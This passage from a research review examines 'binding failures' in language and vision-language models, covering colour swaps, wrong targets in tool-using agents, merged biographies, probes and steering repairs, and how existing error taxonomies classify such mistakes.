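The photographs give similar but weaker evidence. Swap rates varied widely among the seven models, while the share of answers that fit no object varied little, so the two kinds of error do not simply rise and fall together. But cropping suggested that many of the swaps were misread colours, so the models probably differ less in true binding errors than in swap rates.

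### Right tool, wrong target

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, argue that binding failures are a separate class of error in AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a calendar. An agent asked to email Alex about a launch may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex. Babu and Indukuri call this an entity binding failure and distinguish it from choosing the wrong tool.

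Five models each attempted 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking with each of six methods for choosing actions, for 300 runs per method. None of the methods chose the wrong tool, but the four that made the agent act directly chose the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs. The table shows the results for the simplest method, which gave the model the request, the available tools and the candidate targets.

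| Type of task | What makes the target hard to identify | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Only one candidate fits | 0% |
| Document version | Several versions of a document exist | 0% |
| Account collision | Several customer records could fit | 0% |
| Near duplicate | Candidates have very similar titles or details | 0% |
| Name collision | People or objects share a name | 20% |
| Cross-system | One name appears in several systems | 20% |
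| Temporal | The answer depends on a date, version or particular event | 100% |
| True ambiguity | Nothing in the request or records settles it | 100% |

These percentages imply 78 wrong targets, of which 25 came from truly ambiguous requests. Those requests had no single correct pairing. If someone asks an agent to delete "the old launch plan" and there are several, the agent should ask which one, but this method's instructions required it to act. The ambiguity and the requirement to act explain these 25 errors without any binding failure.

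Another 40 wrong targets came from temporal tasks, which every model failed every time. Typically, the model rescheduled an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event the researchers meant. If the models were confusing two events they had represented correctly, we would expect them to succeed sometimes. Failure on every run suggests that all five models interpreted the requests differently from the researchers or lacked a cue they needed.

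That leaves 13 possible binding errors in 300 runs, though some of those requests may also have been unclear. The near-duplicates also count against interference as an explanation, since interference should cause the most errors where candidates are most alike.

Babu and Indukuri designed the tasks to isolate confusion about targets, so the absence of wrong-tool errors is less informative than it looks. It shows that checking an agent's choice of tool is not enough to catch its mistakes, but not that those mistakes share a mechanism with swaps in a list. Matching "the launch" to a calendar entry also differs from remembering which attribute belongs to which person, although both can be called binding.

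### True statements in a false biography

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied errors that look more like lost pairings. For each of 500 names shared by several people on Wikipedia, they retrieved five short passages and asked models to write a biography from them. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a figure in American football.

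The usual way to score such a text is to split it into short statements and check each one separately. That method gives the biography of Hanley a perfect score. Chiang and Lee therefore also required all statements that seem to describe one person to be true of the same person. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 texts per model.

| Model | True when checked separately | True of one person | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
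|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu when the annotators checked statements separately but did worse when the statements had to fit one person. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at distinguishing between people. Because the two scores rank the models in opposite orders, they are good evidence that binding failures are distinct from other false outputs. Model size helped little in a larger automatic evaluation, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 86.4% on the stricter measure and the smaller one scored 86.0%.

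These errors involve pairings in the prompt rather than recombined stored facts, since the statements came from the retrieved passages. But the models may not have lost any pairings. The instructions were to write a biography of "the person" and included a warning that some search results might be irrelevant, which suggests that only one person was of interest. A model that treated the two Hanleys as one man would have been wrong about the number of people, rather than have lost the link between each fact and its person. The passage titles often distinguished the people, which gave the models the information needed to avoid this mistake.

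### Looking for an internal mark

One possible mark in text is disagreement between the model's answer and a probe's. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score for detecting errors:

score = probe's confidence, if the probe and the model agree

score = −(probe's confidence), if they disagree

A low score suggests that the model is wrong. Each method was tested on how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079. It beat predictive entropy, a general measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, by only 0.025, which could be due to chance. This test measures how well the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, which is easier than distinguishing binding errors from other wrong answers.

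The same experiments suggest that there is more than one kind of prompt error. Across 14 models, the probe found the right word in a larger share of errors when the model was more accurate overall (a rank correlation of 0.63). If errors where the probe can find the right word are one kind of binding error, errors about replaced pairings may be another, because the probe did little better than chance on them.

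*Formalizing the Binding Problem* takes a more specific approach for images, training one probe to identify the features in a scene and another to identify the objects. In a pure binding failure, the feature probe should detect red, blue, a square and a circle, but the object probe should fail to determine which shape is red. If the network had misread a colour, the feature probe should fail too. The paper uses these probes to measure how much pairing information an encoder keeps, but they could also classify a vision-language model's individual errors.

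The weak location tags that Assouel and colleagues found are the best candidate for an internal mark of binding failures, because strengthening them corrected some of the errors. Attention to similar distractors is a weaker candidate, since *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* measured it only as an average over images.

Yu and colleagues distinguished missing attributes from those that are present but not selected. For stored facts, this distinction could identify failed selection, but it applies to every kind of wrong answer, not only binding failures. A model asked for Marie Curie's birthplace could fail to select "Warsaw" and answer with Pierre Curie's birthplace, a common guess or an invented town.

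### A repair that works only for these errors

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) show how to run this test in *HACK*, though they apply it to a different distinction. They asked three models trivia questions six times each. They counted a fact as known to a model if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. They then changed the prompts, for example by adding typos or an instruction to be truthful, and collected new errors on known facts. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful.

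Such errors occurred on about 4% to 14% of the known facts. The researchers then steered the models' activations away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and towards that of right ones. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of errors on unknown facts. The researchers calculated a separate steering direction for each group, so the difference is not just due to a shared direction suiting one group better.

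*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found a similar contrast. Seven correction methods fixed an average of 29.5% of detected errors when the model could answer the question in other wordings, but only 3.9% when it never answered correctly. Both results support a distinction between errors where the model has accessible knowledge of the answer and errors where it doesn't. Neither study tested whether its corrections worked better for recombined facts than for other errors on known facts.

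The equivalent test on prompts would apply the same repair to binding errors and to other errors of similar difficulty, such as wrong counts or misread instructions. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested steering only on binding tasks, so they could not show that its effect was specific to binding errors. Restating the right pair is even less specific, since it would help a model that had overlooked the information for any reason.

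Babu and Indukuri's remedy for wrong targets was a confidence gate that allowed an action only when one candidate was clearly better than the rest. It eliminated all 78 wrong targets, but the share of tasks the agents completed correctly fell from 74.0% to 31.7%, a loss of about 127 correct actions. The gate prevents errors by making the agent act less often, whatever the source of its uncertainty. That may be worthwhile when the action is deleting a customer's records, but it does not help identify a class of errors.

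In images, listing objects one at a time is a more promising test because it should reduce interference between objects without giving the model new information about any of them. If it repairs only binding, it would reduce swaps between objects and leave misread colours on single objects unchanged. Cropping is a less specific test because it can also enlarge the object and make its colour easier to read.

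### Where taxonomies place these errors

Existing taxonomies mostly sort false outputs by what they contradict or by whether the model has the right information. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) takes the first approach and defines 11 categories of error in generated text. If a model swapped the attributes of people in a prompt, the error would be a "contradiction with input content". A recombined stored fact, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris", could be classed as either a "factual recall error", which concerns a single fact, or a "factual inference error", which includes confusion between individuals or events.

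Xu and colleagues trained a model to detect all 11 categories of error. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its reports that are right, was 71 out of 100 for contradictions with the input but 27 for factual inference errors. It found 9 of the 54 inference errors in the test. When the researchers gave it relevant Wikipedia passages, its score for inference errors rose to 52, while its score for factual recall errors barely changed.

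This makes sense if statements that combine several true facts look plausible until someone checks how the facts fit together. But 54 cases is a small sample, and GPT-4o originally wrote the errors on request, so the results may not apply to mistakes models make naturally.

The taxonomy in *HACK* classifies errors by whether the model had the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it was, regardless of the form of the wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* also sorts errors by whether the model can reach the right answer, and tests this by rewording the question. The table shows where three examples would go.

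| Error | By what it contradicts | By whether the model knows the fact | By rewording the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice placed in Bob's country | Contradiction with input content | Not covered | Not covered |
| Marie Curie born in Paris, by a model that can also answer "Warsaw" | Factual recall or inference error | Error despite knowledge | Semantic illusion |
| The same answer from a model that never gives "Warsaw" | Factual recall or inference error | Error from lack of knowledge | Confabulation |

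Both knowledge-based studies use questions without supporting text, so their categories do not cover prompt errors. Extending the rewording test to prompts would cause a problem. Suppose that a model has lost a pairing and guesses afresh among eight words each time someone rewords the question. Its chance of being right at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

With only two possible answers, the chance is 99.9%. Most lost pairings would therefore be mistaken for information that the model had but did not use. A fair test would require more right answers than guessing would produce.

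*Attention Deficits in Language Models* proposes the category *procedural hallucination* for cases where the prompt fully determines the answer and the model still gets it wrong. The category excludes errors caused by gaps in stored knowledge, but it includes cases where a model counts the letters in a word correctly and then reports the wrong total. Within this category, the paper counts any wrong choice from its candidate list as a binding error, even if the chosen word does not belong to any key in the prompt.

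### One class, several faults or the effect of frequency

The best argument for a single class is that similarity causes errors in all three settings. Models confuse similar keys in prompts, they describe images less accurately when objects share features, and their knowledge of real cities degrades when they learn about places with realistic names. A system that reuses the same codes for many things has to represent which codes go together, and overlap between the codes plausibly makes this harder in each setting.

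However, overlap within a prompt or an image affects activations while the model processes that one input, whereas overlap in fine-tuning changes the weights and so also affects later inputs. "Interference between similar things" is also too broad to single out binding errors, since it includes misreading a blurred letter or confusing two words with similar meanings.

Researchers have found different faults even within prompts, which strengthens the case for several faults. Tang and colleagues traced some errors to a "remove" tag, while in other cases distracting text stops the model from fetching a pairing. Erasing the tag corrected many of the errors it caused, but there is no reason to expect that to help with distracting text.

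Different faults could still be subtypes of one class, much as Yu and colleagues found two faults behind wrong answers about stored facts. But if the subtypes had no identifying feature or fix in common, the class would do little more than describe the output, as the word "swap" already does.

A third view is that most of these errors just reflect what is common in the training data. This explains some stored-fact errors well, particularly those where a frequent fact displaces a rare one, and it can explain why a model calls a green banana yellow when the banana is next to a lemon. It does not explain errors on lists of random pairs well, because no answer there is more common for one noun than for another. A frequent word might still have an advantage over a rare one, but it would have that advantage whichever noun the question named.

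The biographies also provide little support for frequency as an explanation. When the passages described several people with the same name and a model wrote about only one of them, it chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases. Random guessing between two candidates would give 50%. But this tests which person a model chooses, not whether it puts facts about a famous person into someone else's biography.

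Simhi and colleagues provide indirect evidence about stored facts by comparing pairs of models on questions that both could answer. They looked at which questions each model got wrong after the prompt was changed. Both models failed on only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If errors at the same rates were unrelated, the overlap would be roughly 2% to 7%, so the models share some weak points. But if the frequency of facts on the web determined most of these errors, models trained on similar text should have failed on more of the same questions.

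### Prompt tags and stored facts

The case for treating errors about prompts and errors about stored facts as one class would be much stronger if models used the same tags for pairs in a prompt and for facts in their weights. They seem unlikely to do so when answering a simple question about a stored fact. According to Dai and colleagues, a tag represents an item's place in the order of mention, and a fact learned in training has no place in the current prompt. The question "Where was Marie Curie born?" also names only one person, so the model has no one else in the prompt to distinguish her from.

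Tags can, however, determine which stored fact a model recalls. Feng and Steinhardt used prompts that left the model to supply the capital city. When they swapped the tags, the model named the capital of the other person's country. The capital's name came from the weights, but the tag determined which country's capital the model recalled. A fault in the tags could therefore place Alice in Bangkok even if all the model's stored facts about France and Thailand were correct.

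For stored facts, the nearest evidence comes from Wang and Sun's work on the reversal curse. Other researchers have tried to overcome the curse by training models on reversed or rearranged sentences, but Wang and Sun object that these models still do not store the two directions as one fact. Their own networks improved when they changed how the networks represent entities. This result supports the idea that stored facts have their own binding problem, but does not connect that problem to the tags that models use for prompts.

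In a direct test, a researcher would write a prompt naming two people whose birthplaces the model knows, such as Marie Curie and Isaac Newton, exchange the tags at their names, and ask either "Where was the first person born?" or "Where was Marie Curie born?" The exchange should change the answer to the first question, because the model has to use the order of mention to find the name. If it also changed the answer to the second, then recall of stored facts would depend on prompt tags even when the name is enough to find the fact, and some apparent recombined facts would be swaps between people in the prompt.
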